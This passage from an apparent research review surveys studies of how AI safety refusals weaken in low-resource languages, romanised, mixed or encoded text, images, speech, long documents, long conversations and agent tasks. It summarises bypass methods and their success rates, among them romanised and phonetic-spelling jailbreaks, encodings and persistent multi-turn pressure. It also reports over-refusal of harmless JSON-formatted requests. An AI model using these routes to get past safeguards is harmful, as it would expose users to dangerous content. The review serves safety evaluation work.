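On Qwen, the average score fell from easy to hard by 0.003 in English, 0.017 in high-resource languages, 0.042 in medium-resource ones and 0.276 in low-resource ones. Poor translation doesn't seem to explain the difference. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese prompts kept their meaning about equally well in translation, but the score fell five to ten times as much in Telugu as in the other two.

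Word fragmentation may explain part of the drop. Qwen splits Telugu text into about eight tokens for each word of the English original, compared with about one for Mandarin. Once Balani and Panda accounted for fragmentation, resource level no longer had a statistically significant effect, but with only nine languages they could not separate the effects of the two. Hindi does not fit the fragmentation explanation well, because Qwen splits it about as finely as Amharic, yet Hindi's score fell far less.

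Balani and Panda at one point describe the 200 "harmful" prompts as safe requests that resemble unsafe ones, in which case the test would not measure harm detection. This is probably a slip in the write-up, because XSTest has 200 unsafe and 250 safe prompts, the same numbers they used.

Their result weakens the case for a pure action failure, especially since Aziz and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-7B in Swahili and Amharic. Part of the signal that survives in Amharic may reflect topic or phrasing. But that does not fully explain the missing refusals, because a model that can separate bomb-making from recipes has enough information to refuse requests about bomb-making, even if it struggles with borderline questions. The result is a bigger problem for the repair, because a threshold low enough to catch most harmful Amharic requests would probably also block many harmless questions that contain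 alarming words.

### Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, found an even weaker signal in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Native speakers corrected machine translations of harmful prompts and then wrote a version of each that suited the local culture. Oppong and colleagues computed the difference between harmful and harmless averages in English and in each African language, without scaling it to length 1. They then measured how much of the English difference remained:

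retained share = (English difference · other difference) / (English difference · English difference)

The share was below 10% in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and language in the main results. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at about 27%. Localising the prompts barely changed the direction of the difference. On average, the models had about a 1% chance of producing a standard refusal phrase.

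Oppong and colleagues conclude that the models understand the requests but that this information doesn't reach whatever triggers a refusal. A small retained share is compatible with their conclusion. If harmful prompts score 8 points above harmless ones in English but only 0.8 points above them in Hausa, the retained share is 10%. A lower threshold could still separate harmful from harmless prompts in Hausa if scores varied very little within each group.

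But for the literal translations, the share was negative in six of the 12 combinations, including Hausa and Amharic in Llama. In these combinations, harmful prompts scored slightly lower on the English direction than harmless ones, so lowering the threshold on that direction wouldn't help. The models may still represent harm in some other way, but these measurements don't show it.

The models' answers are also ambiguous evidence. Oppong and colleagues cite a fluent Swahili answer in which Mistral complied with a harmful request. This shows that the model understood the language, but not that it recognised the harm. Native speakers also found repetition, sudden switches to other languages and corrupted Amharic script. A model that produces such text may be unable to write a standard refusal even if it has detected the harm. Oppong and colleagues acknowledge this problem and describe their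 evidence as correlational.

### Telling the two failures apart

The two explanations make different predictions that researchers can test.

| Test | Recognition failure predicts | Action failure predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the scores of harmful requests and similar harmless ones | The scores overlap | Harmful requests score higher |
| Add the harmfulness direction to every prompt | Refusals of both kinds rise about equally | Mainly refusals of harmful requests rise |
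| Train on more ordinary text in the language | Refusals of harmful requests rise | Refusals change little |

The second test matters because adding the direction can make a model refuse any request. Refusals of harmful requests must rise much more than refusals of harmless ones to count as evidence that the model recognizes harm. Aziz and colleagues' repair is a weak version of this test because their classifier selected which prompts to strengthen.

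Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, ran a stronger version on Sarvam-30B, a model built for English and the major Indian languages. They paired each harmful request with a similar harmless one and translated both into Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. When they added the harmfulness direction throughout the answer, the model refused 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered but only 4% of the harmless ones. Adding a random direction of the same strength led to refusals in about 13% of cases.

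This is good evidence for an action failure. In the middle of the network, the harmfulness directions for English and the Indian languages were also nearly parallel (a similarity of about 0.9 out of 1). The refusal formed in later layers, where the parts of the network linked to harm hardly overlapped between English and the Indian languages. But Sarvam-30B has had far more exposure to these languages than most models have had to Twi. It also reasons mostly in English before answering, which may help it recognise harm.

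Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, found that the separation between harmful and harmless prompts in Qwen2.5-14B fell from 0.356 in English to 0.169 in Belarusian, 0.065 in Tajik and 0.046 in Bashkir, on the scale Wang and colleagues used. Adding the English refusal direction cut compliance with harmful requests from 24% to 1% in Belarusian, but only from 92% to 43% in Tajik and from 88% to 41% in Bashkir. Belarusian is close to Russian, which may have helped.

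The signal in Bashkir was also strongest several layers later than in English, so a researcher who checks only the layer that works best for English could wrongly conclude that the signal is missing in Bashkir.

### Estimating safety in an untested language

If a model understands that a request in some language is harmful but fails to refuse it, good scores on general knowledge tests in that language offer little reassurance about safety. Testing the model with clearly harmful requests in that language would reveal the weakness.

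If the problem is recognition, such a test is not enough, because the model may also give dangerous answers to innocent questions or refuse many harmless requests. The developer would also need to ask innocent questions on risky subjects and check the answers and refusals.

Results from a related language are a poor substitute for either test, as the gap between Czech and Slovak shows. Aziz and colleagues calibrated their classifier on one low-resource language and applied it to another, and found that neither language family nor script consistently predicted how well the calibration carried over. Swahili and Yoruba belong to the same family, but the result for that pair depended heavily on the model.

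Internal scores can help a developer decide which languages to examine first, but they cannot replace graded answers, because a model may detect harm and still comply. These experiments used open models with at most about 30 billion parameters. Outsiders cannot read the activations of the leading closed models, so only the developers of those models can find out whether the same failures occur in them.

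## What happens when text is mixed, romanised, misspelled or encoded?

Models misunderstand mixed, romanised and misspelled text more often than standard text, but they don't always answer it less safely. The highest failure rates come from small models and from prompts that researchers altered to get around refusals. Ordinary people often mix languages, romanise words and misspell them, but few safety studies use messages they wrote.

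### How a tokenizer splits unusual text

*Script Gap* (Khullar, Desai and colleagues, 2025) quotes a WhatsApp message to an Indian maternal health service: "8 month kya kuch krna chaiye ky ni krna chaiye". The user asked what to do and what to avoid in the eighth month of pregnancy. The message is in Hindi, but it uses Latin letters, leaves out vowels and includes an English word. *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) cites an estimate that more than 40% of real messages to language models contain typing or grammatical errors. Other messages come from programs, which may put the text inside computer code or JSON, a format that labels each piece of data.

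Before a model processes any text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens from a fixed list. Developers build the list from letter sequences that occur often in a large sample of text. A common English word is usually one token, while a rare spelling may become several, so "tomorrow" might be one token and "tomorow" two or three. Romanised Hindi has no standard spelling, so the same word can produce different tokens in different messages. Some of its words also look like English ones, such as those in "hum log", which means "we".

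A model has trained less on unusual token sequences, so it may misread the request. Even if it interprets the request correctly, it may not refuse, because most of the refusals it was trained on were in standard English. Context often compensates for a single typing error. When David and colleagues introduced typing errors, the model's activations changed sharply at the misspelled word, but the effect fell below 15% of its original size within about ten tokens.

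### Romanised text

Khullar and colleagues studied 3,153 real messages to a health service in English, Nepali and five Indian languages. Eight models sorted each message into emergency, non-emergency or insufficient information. The five best models averaged 1 to 8 points lower on romanised messages than on messages in the language's own script, on a 100-point scale that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. In Nepali the gap reached 24 points.

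Khullar and colleagues tested whether the gap arose only because people who write in Latin letters ask different questions. They had GPT-4o translate 453 health prompts into each language in both scripts, and the gap remained, at 5.4 points on average.

A lower score does not necessarily mean more danger. The table shows how the four best models labelled real emergencies.

| Label given to an emergency | Own script | Romanised |
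|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 66.8% | 65.4% |
| Insufficient information | 11.9% | 19.4% |
| Non-emergency | 21.2% | 15.3% |

The models were less likely to classify a romanised emergency as a non-emergency, and more likely to classify it as too vague. Romanisation might therefore make users slightly safer if the service asks a follow-up question whenever a message is too vague, but it leaves them slightly worse off if the service does nothing. Khullar and colleagues warn of nearly 2 million extra errors among the service's 41 million users, but that figure includes errors of every kind. They also assume that 56% of all messages are romanised, as in their sample, which they had balanced across languages.

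They also checked whether Qwen3-32B had understood the messages it mislabelled. It had understood 73% of those in romanised Hindi but misunderstood 74% of those in romanised Telugu. This resembles the split between action and recognition failures in low-resource languages. Converting romanised messages into their native script raised a larger Qwen model's score from 70.5 to 78.0, almost matching its score on messages that users had written in that script.

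For harmful requests, the effect of romanisation can be far larger. In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) sent 385 harmful requests in 18 languages to three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Llama-3.1-8B failed to refuse 15% of the requests when they were in Hindi script and 99% when they were romanised. In Yoruba, which already uses Latin letters, converting the requests to a phonetic spelling brought the rate of non-refusal to 0% on the other two models.

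Ifebi and colleagues designed these inputs as attacks and used software to produce the spelling, which probably differs from what people type. They also counted every non-refusal as a failure. An irrelevant answer from a model that misread the request would therefore count as unsafe, so the rise in harmful answers may be much smaller than 84 points. The result is a good reason to test romanised Hindi, but it does not give the failure rate for Hindi speakers.

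### Answers in JSON

Programs that use a model often need its answer in JSON so that they can read it automatically. *IndicJR* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested how this requirement affects refusals in 12 models, using 45,216 prompts in 12 South Asian languages. In the JSON version, the model had to state whether it would comply, refuse or abstain, and give a reason, while in the other version it could answer freely.

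The JSON requirement made models refuse many harmless requests. GPT-4o refused 65% of plain harmless requests in JSON and Llama 3.3 70B refused about 92%, while neither refused any in free text. A developer that tests a model only in a chat window could badly misjudge how it behaves inside another program.

Pattnayak and Chowdhuri also conclude that JSON does not stop jailbreaks, a finding that *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* repeats. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, had a "jailbreak success rate" of 98%, but this measures how often it followed manipulative instructions that the researchers had added to harmless tasks, such as working with a Wikipedia passage. It does not show that the model produced anything harmful.

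The benchmark also has genuinely harmful requests. When models could answer freely, they failed to refuse between 12% and 21% of these, but there were only 60 prompts, or five per language. When models had to answer in JSON, the researchers searched the answers for unsafe words and for a marker hidden in each prompt. For ten of the 12 models, these appeared in about 2% of answers or fewer. A word search can miss harmful advice, so it is unclear whether the JSON requirement made harmful answers more or less common.

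The same problem affects the benchmark's result for romanised text. Romanisation lowered the average "success" rate in JSON from 75.5% to 41.6%. Because the tasks were harmless, this drop mostly means that the models did less of what users asked, not that they became safer. Invalid JSON also counted as abstaining, so confused answers lowered the rate too. Token fragmentation correlated only weakly with the results (about 0.3), which would explain roughly a tenth of the variation.

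### Two languages in one message

*Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) found that mixing Chinese and English did not generally make models less safe. The study tested five models on 370 harmful requests, each in its original English and in four other versions, one of which had Chinese noun phrases in an English sentence. The mixed version changed the rate of harmful answers by at most 1.1 percentage points for four models and lowered it from 14.9% to 6.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

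Different versions drew harmful answers on different requests, though. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a harmful answer to at least one of the five versions for 27.8% of the requests. An attacker who tried all five would succeed almost twice as often as with English alone, while someone who sent only the mixed version would get less than half as many harmful answers.

A follow-up in October, *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026), had less reassuring results. It divided 190 harmful requests into an instruction and its content. In the harmless request "write a guide to baking bread", for example, the instruction is "write a guide" and the content is "baking bread". The table gives the rates of harmful answers when one part was in Spanish.

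| Model | All English | Instruction in Spanish | Content in Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.2% | 3.7% | 9.6% |
| DeepSeek | 2.1% | 5.3% | 10.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 11.1% | 11.6% | 22.6% |

Three of the models failed more often when the content was in Spanish. The content is usually longer than the instruction, so the cause may be the amount of Spanish rather than its position. The counts are also small. Gemini's rates correspond to 18 harmful answers with Spanish content and 6 in English.

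Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate for English requests was 15.1% in the August test and 3.2% in October, although both sets of requests came from the same pool. One likely reason is that an automatic check in October removed every copyright request and nearly all those about chemical and biological harm. The graders and the limits on answer length also differed. Either rate may therefore be a poor estimate of harm in a developer's own traffic.

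Software assembled the mixed-language prompts in both tests, so they may not reflect how bilingual people write. In October, an automatic grader rated 95% of the prompts in a single-language version at least 3 out of 5 for naturalness, but only 44% of those in one of the mixed versions.

Earlier tests that treated language mixing as an attack found much higher rates. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* cites success rates of 67% for GPT-3.5 and 40% for GPT-4. In *Attributional Safety Failures in Large Language Models under Code-Mixed Perturbations* (2025), deliberately altered mixed-language prompts raised the rate for a small model, phi-4B, from 9% to 69%. Zhou and colleagues suggest that models have improved since the early tests, and that some attack studies did not check whether the altered prompts kept their harmful meaning.

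It is often hard to tell whether a result comes from a test that used adversarial prompts. *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English* (Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 43 papers and found that only 30% of the datasets are explicitly described as containing adversarial prompts. The others may contain none, or may contain some that their creators didn't mention.

Code-switching can also cause problems when the request is harmless. *OLA* (2026) describes models that answered mixed Korean and English questions with stray words in Chinese or Cyrillic script, which could matter in instructions for taking a medicine. Most safety classifiers tested in *PolyGuard* (2025) performed worse on code-switched text than on English. In speech, code-switching appears to have little effect on refusals. *SpeechJBB* (2026) reports an average refusal rate of 81.5% for requests in one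 language and 79.3% for those that mixed English with another language.

### Dialect and typing errors

People who write in dialect may get fewer refusals. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports that dialect writers received less filtered answers on sensitive topics than users who wrote in standard English and stated their background in a profile. The profiles may explain part of the difference. Fewer refusals don't always mean more harm, because some of the unfiltered answers were historically accurate information that the other users did not get.

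Typing errors rarely hide what a user wants. David and colleagues had an automatic grader compare clean and misspelled messages, and it found the same intent in 94.6% of pairs. In their examples, Llama-3.1-8B responded to a malicious message with a few errors much as it did to the original, but one with every second word misspelled got past its safety training. These are single examples, so they do not show how often this happens.

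Typing errors can also weaken safeguards other than the model's own refusals. David and colleagues tested a classifier that reads the model's activations to detect malicious messages. At a setting that wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages, it caught 97.4% of malicious messages without typing errors and 85.4% of those with about three errors each.

Misspellings may also cause harm by leading models to answer innocent questions wrongly, for example by giving the wrong dose for a misspelled drug name. A better refusal rate would not prevent such errors. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) simulated mistakes based on each language's keyboard layout and found that both small and large models performed worse.

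### Encoded text

Models can read some encodings better than their safety training covers them. A model can learn common encodings from examples on the web, but the refusals in its training are mostly in plain language. It may therefore understand and answer an encoded request that it would refuse in plain text. As models get better at decoding, they may become able to answer requests that they previously could not read. Similarly, a model that was safe in a language only because it could not understand it may lose that safety when it learns the language.

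It is hard to say how large this gap is in current models. Anthropic's combined result for Claude Fable 5.1 in seven languages does not give a separate failure rate for encoded requests, and neither do OpenAI's main tests of GPT-6 Astra. Results for romanised or mixed text are a poor substitute, because a model may have been trained on plenty of romanised Hindi but very little text in a particular encoding.

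Millions of people romanise their language because it is easier to type, but someone who encodes a harmful request is probably trying to avoid a safeguard. Most other encoded messages, such as puzzles or data from a program, are likely to be harmless. The harmful-output rate for encoded text therefore depends heavily on how many attackers use encodings, which a benchmark cannot measure. Still, if encoded text made up 0.01% of messages and were 100 times as risky as the rest (both invented figures), it would account for only about 1% of harmful outputs.

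### Why traffic shares are hard to measure

Romanisation, code-switching and typing errors occur in many languages, often in the same message, and traffic logs rarely label them. Each turn in WildChat does have a language label, but a label such as "Hindi" does not show which script the user typed in, and a message that is half Hindi and half English may be labelled as either.

Language detectors can also misidentify the language of romanised text. In Khullar and colleagues' sample, 702 of the 860 Hindi messages were romanised. A detector that recognised Hindi only in its own script would miss 82% of them and might count many as English.

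Such errors can distort an estimate of total harm. Suppose that 2% of a product's messages are in Hindi and the rest are in English, and that Hindi, in either script, has ten times the harmful-output rate of English. If the detector misses 82% of the Hindi messages, the developer will believe that Hindi makes up less than 0.4% of traffic. Its forecast of total harm will then be about 12% too low, even if its test results for both languages are correct.

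The share of messages that count as mixed or misspelled also depends on the definition. A Hindi sentence with the word "doctor" could count as code-switching or as ordinary Hindi. The estimate that over 40% of messages contain errors includes small mistakes that hardly affect a model, so it does not show how many messages are hard to understand.

A developer also cannot safely assume that the share of romanised messages in one language applies to another. Hindi and Marathi use the same script, but users had romanised 82% of the Hindi messages in Khullar and colleagues' sample and only 39% of the Marathi ones.

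## What happens with images, speech and long documents?

Most current models refuse a clearly stated harmful request even if it comes with a picture or is inside a long document. They do worse when the harm is clear only from several parts of the input combined, or when a user keeps pressing over many messages. A model can also misread a label or mishear a word and give a dangerous answer to an innocent question.

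### How a model reads a picture

A language model represents each token of text as a list of numbers. To let it accept pictures, developers add a second network called a vision encoder. Software cuts the picture into small squares, and the encoder turns each square into a list of numbers describing its content. A small connecting network converts these lists into the format the language model uses for text tokens. The model then processes them together with the user's message, much as if the message were a few hundred words longer.

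A model that learned from text examples to refuse harmful requests may not refuse the same requests in images. Even if it can read every word of a photographed note, its activations may differ from those for the typed version. They may score lower on the harmfulness direction, as activations for requests in low-resource languages did.

A user can also split a request between a picture and a message. "How do I make this?" is harmless with a photo of bread but dangerous with a photo of a bomb. The model has to combine the two parts to detect the harmful request, and a filter that checks only the text will miss it.

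### Seven models under one protocol

*A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8*, from January 2026, covers five models that accept both text and images and two that only generate images. The five models answered more than 1,000 text prompts from five collections, one of them in Chinese, and 4,852 prompts with images from four collections. The prompts with images include offensive memes, questions about several pictures at once, and messages that look harmless but become dangerous when paired with a particular photo.

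An automatic grader, Qwen3Guard, judged all the answers except those to a multiple-choice quiz about social stereotypes, where the correct option counted as safe. The table gives the percentage of safe answers, averaged over collections. The column that excludes the quiz is recalculated from the published scores.

| Model | Text | Text without the quiz | Text with images | Attacks in text | Attacks with images |
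|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 91.6% | 90.0% | 92.1% | 54.3% | 97.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.1% | 85.3% | 82.5% | 41.2% | 75.4% |
| Doubao 1.8 | 82.1% | 84.9% | 72.0% | 31.4% | 58.7% |
| Qwen3-VL | 80.2% | 89.0% | 83.3% | 33.4% | 78.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 66.6% | 65.8% | 68.0% | 46.4% | 68.3% |

Excluding a quiz about stereotypes, Qwen3-VL was less safe with images than with text. The published averages include the quiz, which makes the model look safer with images. It chose the correct option for only 45% of the quiz questions, but a wrong answer about a stereotype is not the same as help with a crime.

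Doubao had the largest gap between text and images. Without the quiz, its failure rate was 15.1% in text and 28.0% with images, or about 1.8 times as high. GPT-5.2's failure rate with images was about 0.8 times its rate in text. Suppose 10% of messages contain images (an invented figure), harmful requests are equally common in both formats, and innocent requests never lead to harm. Messages with images would then account for 17% of harmful outputs from Doubao and 8% from GPT-5.2.

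These ratios are rough because the text and image prompts contain different requests. A cleaner test would present each request once as text and once as an image. The averages also weight every collection equally, although one has 3,785 prompts and another has 167. Weighting every prompt equally would lower Doubao's safe rate with images from 72.0% to 66.6%, but neither weighting reflects what users send.

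The models scored between 87% and 98% on the smallest collection, in which the danger comes from combining a message with a photo. These scores may be too high because Qwen3Guard works on text, so it may label advice as safe when it is dangerous only because of something in the photo.

All five models resisted image attacks better than text attacks, but the methods differed too much for a fair comparison. The text attacks applied 30 known jailbreak methods to 100 harmful requests, and in some of them another model revised the attack after each answer. GPT-5.2 withstood all 30 methods for only 6% of the requests. The image attacks came from fixed collections, because generating new attack images for each model would have taken too long.

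The test in 18 languages measured how well models recognized unsafe prompts and answers, not whether they refused unsafe requests. Their F1 score combines the share of unsafe items they caught with the share of their warnings that were correct. A perfect score is 1. On prompts from a standard collection, GPT-5.2 scored between 0.84 and 0.88 in every language. On prompts from a harder collection, based on different countries' AI rules, GPT-5.2 averaged 0.84 and Doubao 0.33.

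The safety report attributes low scores in Japanese and Hindi to a divide between high- and low-resource languages. This explanation is doubtful, since Japanese has plenty of text on the web and GPT-5.2 scored slightly higher in Arabic than in English. The 18 languages tested don't include lower-resource languages such as Swahili or Yoruba.

The report's summary gives Grok 45.97% on languages but ranks Doubao last with 51.75%. Grok's figure looks like a copying error, because its score for regulatory compliance is also 45.97%. Grok's detailed results average about 62%, which would put it ahead of Doubao.

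Recognising harmful prompts in a language did not ensure safe answers in it. Grok scored 0.87 on the standard prompts in English and 0.82 in Chinese. But under one jailbreak attack, it gave safe answers 97% of the time in English and 3% in Chinese.

The two image generators received 315 explicitly harmful text prompts. In the summary, 60% of Nano Banana Pro's responses and 48% of Seedream 4.5's were safe, but in the detailed discussion the figures are 52% and 40%. Either way, both models often produced harmful pictures from text prompts, which is a different problem from responding harmfully to pictures.

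### Newer models and harmless pictures

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra generally gave safer answers than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to forbidden requests that combine text and images. It did worse on hate, but the drop was not statistically significant.

*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) compares eight releases of models that accept several kinds of input. The newer GPT and Claude versions refused less often by default than the older ones, while a newer Qwen model refused more often. Refusals counted as harmless, so the Claude models got low harm scores partly because they declined to answer. Results for an earlier version may no longer apply, so a developer would need to test its current model.

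Tests that check how a model responds to forbidden requests also miss harm from misread pictures. Suppose a father photographs a bottle of fever medicine and asks how much to give his daughter. If the model reads 2.5 ml as 25 ml, it will recommend ten times the right dose. A crumpled label, poor light or an unfamiliar script could make this mistake more likely.

Such mistakes could outnumber harmful answers to harmful requests. In an invented example, users send 1,000 photos with harmful requests and 10,000 with questions about medicines. If the model complies with 5% of the harmful requests and dangerously misreads 1% of the medicine labels, it gives 50 harmful answers to the harmful requests and 100 to the medicine questions. A test of harmful requests would detect only a third of the total. Graders would need to see the photos to detect the rest, because "give 25 ml" can look reasonable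 without the label.

Public traffic statistics do not give the share of messages that contain images. Photos are easy to send from a phone, so users may send them often even though they are rare in safety tests.

### Speech

Some products transcribe speech and pass the text to a language model. If the transcript is correct, the model receives a harmful request as ordinary text and can refuse as usual. Other products feed the sound through an audio encoder, which works much like a vision encoder. Refusals learned from text may carry over less well to this kind of input.

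Strong accents and background noise can cause errors in both designs. If the model mistakes "fifteen milligrams" for "fifty", it may give a dangerous answer to an innocent question. Errors can also make a model look safer in tests, because it cannot help with a harmful request it has misheard.

Mixing languages hardly affected refusals of spoken requests in the SpeechJBB results mentioned earlier, but that comparison does not measure the effects of accents or noise. Testers could measure these by having many speakers record the same questions in quiet rooms and on busy streets, then comparing the model's answers.

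The share of speech in traffic is also unknown. It could be high among people who find typing difficult or whose language is awkward to type on a phone.

### Long documents

A long input can be a long document with a short request, a conversation with many messages, or a task in which the model takes many actions. Safety can weaken differently in each, so a result for one is weak evidence about the others.

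In *LongSafety*, Lu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models on 1,543 documents with an average length of 5,424 words. Workers found web pages on sensitive subjects and wrote instructions likely to cause unsafe answers, such as a request to summarise ways of obtaining personal information for illegal use. Each model answered twice, once with the instruction before the document and once with it after, and the result counted as safe only if both answers were safe. For comparison, the models also received the instruction without the document, and that result depended on a single answer.

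This difference in scoring exaggerates the effect of the document. If a model gives a safe answer 90% of the time and its two answers are independent, both will be safe only 81% of the time, even if the document has no effect. The third column applies this calculation to three of the models.

| Model | Safe, instruction alone | Expected for two independent answers | Safe, with document |
|---|---|---|---|
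| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 89.9% | 80.8% | 77.7% |
| GPT-4o | 73.7% | 54.3% | 40.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.2% | 55.1% | 13.4% |

The scoring could explain most of the drop for Claude but not for Llama. But a model's two answers to the same instruction are probably similar, so the scoring may explain less of the drop than the table suggests. All these models are from 2024 or earlier.

The subject of the document mattered as well as its length. In a smaller experiment with four models, Lu and colleagues found the lowest safe rates with documents related to the request. Unrelated documents and random words of the same length reduced safe rates less. GPT-4o became much less safe when they added 500 words of closely related text, but further text made little difference. The Llama models kept becoming less safe as the text grew.

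Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, tested 15 newer models with 100 harmful requests. They put each request into texts of up to 64,000 tokens, or roughly 100 pages. One version stated the request outright, while in three others the model had to infer the harmful aim from information scattered through the text. The table gives the average percentage of safe answers.

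| Added text | Request stated outright | Harmful aim inferred |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 52–60% |
| 16,000 tokens | 96% | 40–46% |
| 64,000 tokens | 95% | 40–45% |

Length alone hardly affected most models when the request was explicit. GPT-5.2 and both Claude models gave safe answers to all 100 requests at every length. Gemini 3 Flash's share of safe answers fell from 100% to 72% and then 55% as the texts got longer, while the other 14 models stayed at 91% or above in the longest texts. A developer that tested only short requests would have found no difference between Gemini 3 Flash and Claude.

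The models often failed when they had to infer the aim, even without any added text, so length explains less of the problem than the need to combine information. Fu and colleagues also found that models could usually piece together similar harmless requests. They conclude that the models often work out the harmful aim but don't refuse it. More reasoning before the answer led to more refusals, but it used more computing power and did not eliminate unsafe answers.

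An answer counted as unsafe only if it fully met the harmful request, so some of the answers counted as safe gave partial help. The requests come from an old public collection that the models may have seen in training. People with ordinary questions about a lease would rarely send documents like the ones in this test.

Very long pasted messages were uncommon in the older public chat logs, but those logs may omit uploaded files. OpenAI's deployment simulation also left out conversations with attachments. Long documents may therefore be more common in current use than in either source.

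### Long conversations

OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in "common, short exchanges" and can weaken as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentions wanting to die, but give an unsafe answer many messages later. OpenAI did not say how often this happened. According to *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026), a guide for organisations working on the problem, Anthropic has also described difficulty keeping whole conversations safe.

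OpenAI has since reported improvements. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that its latest models were over 95% reliable in a set of difficult long conversations. OpenAI selected these because they were likely to cause failures, so reliability could be higher in ordinary long conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe responses in long conversations improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. A 50% improvement could mean a rise from 60% to 90% or from 20% to 30%.

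OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks better than its predecessor, including over longer interactions. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show how much the model's failure rate rises between the first message and the fiftieth.

Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, measured that rise in three smaller open models. A second copy of each model played a user who kept pursuing a harmful aim, either to get medical advice that should come from a doctor or to get dangerous information about weapons. An automatic grader judged every answer, and the table gives the percentage it judged safe.

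| Model | Subject | 1st answer | 6th answer | 51st answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B | medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B | weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

At least two-thirds of each fall had happened by the sixth answer, and many people send six messages, though few would send fifty pursuing one forbidden request. The simulated user continued after an unsafe answer, so the later rates include conversations that already contained one. The study is good evidence that persistence can make these models more likely to answer unsafely, but it used only one request per subject and one grader, so its exact rates may not apply to other requests.

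*SAFE-Teen* (2026) simulated 32,555 conversations between teenagers and 18 chatbots. After a single objection from the teenager, failures on questions about diagnosis, medication and substance misuse rose by 10 to 12 percentage points. This happened with more than 80% of the chatbots when they had no special instructions for teenagers.

Studies of real conversations also show failures, but they do not isolate the effect of length. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in response to 56.4% of them. *DelusionEval* (2026) gave 677 conversation histories based on real chats to newer chatbots, which still showed behaviour associated with delusions. A comparison with short versions of the same conversations would show how much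 the earlier messages contributed.

Only 3.7% of the conversations in WildChat had more than ten turns, but they contained at least 15% of all turns, because the average conversation had about 2.5 turns. Most safety tests that send a single request provide little evidence about the messages in these long conversations.

### Long agent tasks

An agent is a model that uses tools, such as a web browser or an email account, to carry out a task in many steps. One message from the user can lead to hundreds of actions, so counting messages can make agent tasks look rarer than they are. The risk of harm can also build up with each action. If each action has a 0.01% chance of causing harm (an invented figure) and the chances are independent, a task with 1,000 actions has about a 9.5% chance of causing harm at least once.

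Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, gave four models harmful and harmless agent tasks, padded with up to 200,000 tokens of irrelevant or related text. With random tokens, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate on harmful tasks rose from about 5% to nearly 40%. Grok 4 Fast's rate fell from about 80% to 10% according to the abstract, but by half according to the detailed results. GPT-5 kept refusing at a high rate.

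The two models whose refusals changed most also became much worse at harmless tasks. Grok refused fewer harmful tasks in the longest inputs, but its score on harmless ones fell to zero. GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40%, and its extra refusals may have been a sign of confusion. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of these refusals.

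Real agents rarely have to read 200,000 random tokens. Ordinary prose reduced GPT-4.1-nano's performance less than random tokens did, so the random-token results may overstate the effect of a long work history.

Models can also start to behave unsafely late in a task, even without added text. In *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks that involve tools, unsafe behaviour often appeared only after several safe steps. Some agents refused at first and complied later, though this was uncommon in the strongest models. Claude Opus 4.6 completed only 4% of tasks unsafely, but it refused 17% of harmless tasks.

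Agent tasks differ from chat in more than length. *Tool Specifications Matter* (2026) cites several studies in which agents complied with harmful requests that the same model refused in chat. To measure the effect of length, testers should compare long agent tasks with short ones rather than with chat questions.

### Why longer inputs may weaken refusals

One possible cause is that the model's attention is spread over more text. When a model writes a token, it gives a weight to each earlier token, and the weights add up to 1. If the weights were equal, a 500-token safety instruction would get half the total in a 1,000-token input and 0.5% in a 100,000-token input. Real models concentrate on relevant text, so the loss is usually smaller. Results from Fu and colleagues suggest that spread-out attention is not the main problem in most newer models, because those models still refused a single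 harmful request placed in about 100 pages of text.

Another explanation is that developers train models mostly on short exchanges. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) supports this. OpenAI found that its models retained instructions less well during long tasks, and that one model followed its instructions for longer after it was trained to retain them better. OpenAI's existing tests had also missed some unwanted behaviour in long tasks, and it recommends testing models on tasks as long as those in real use.

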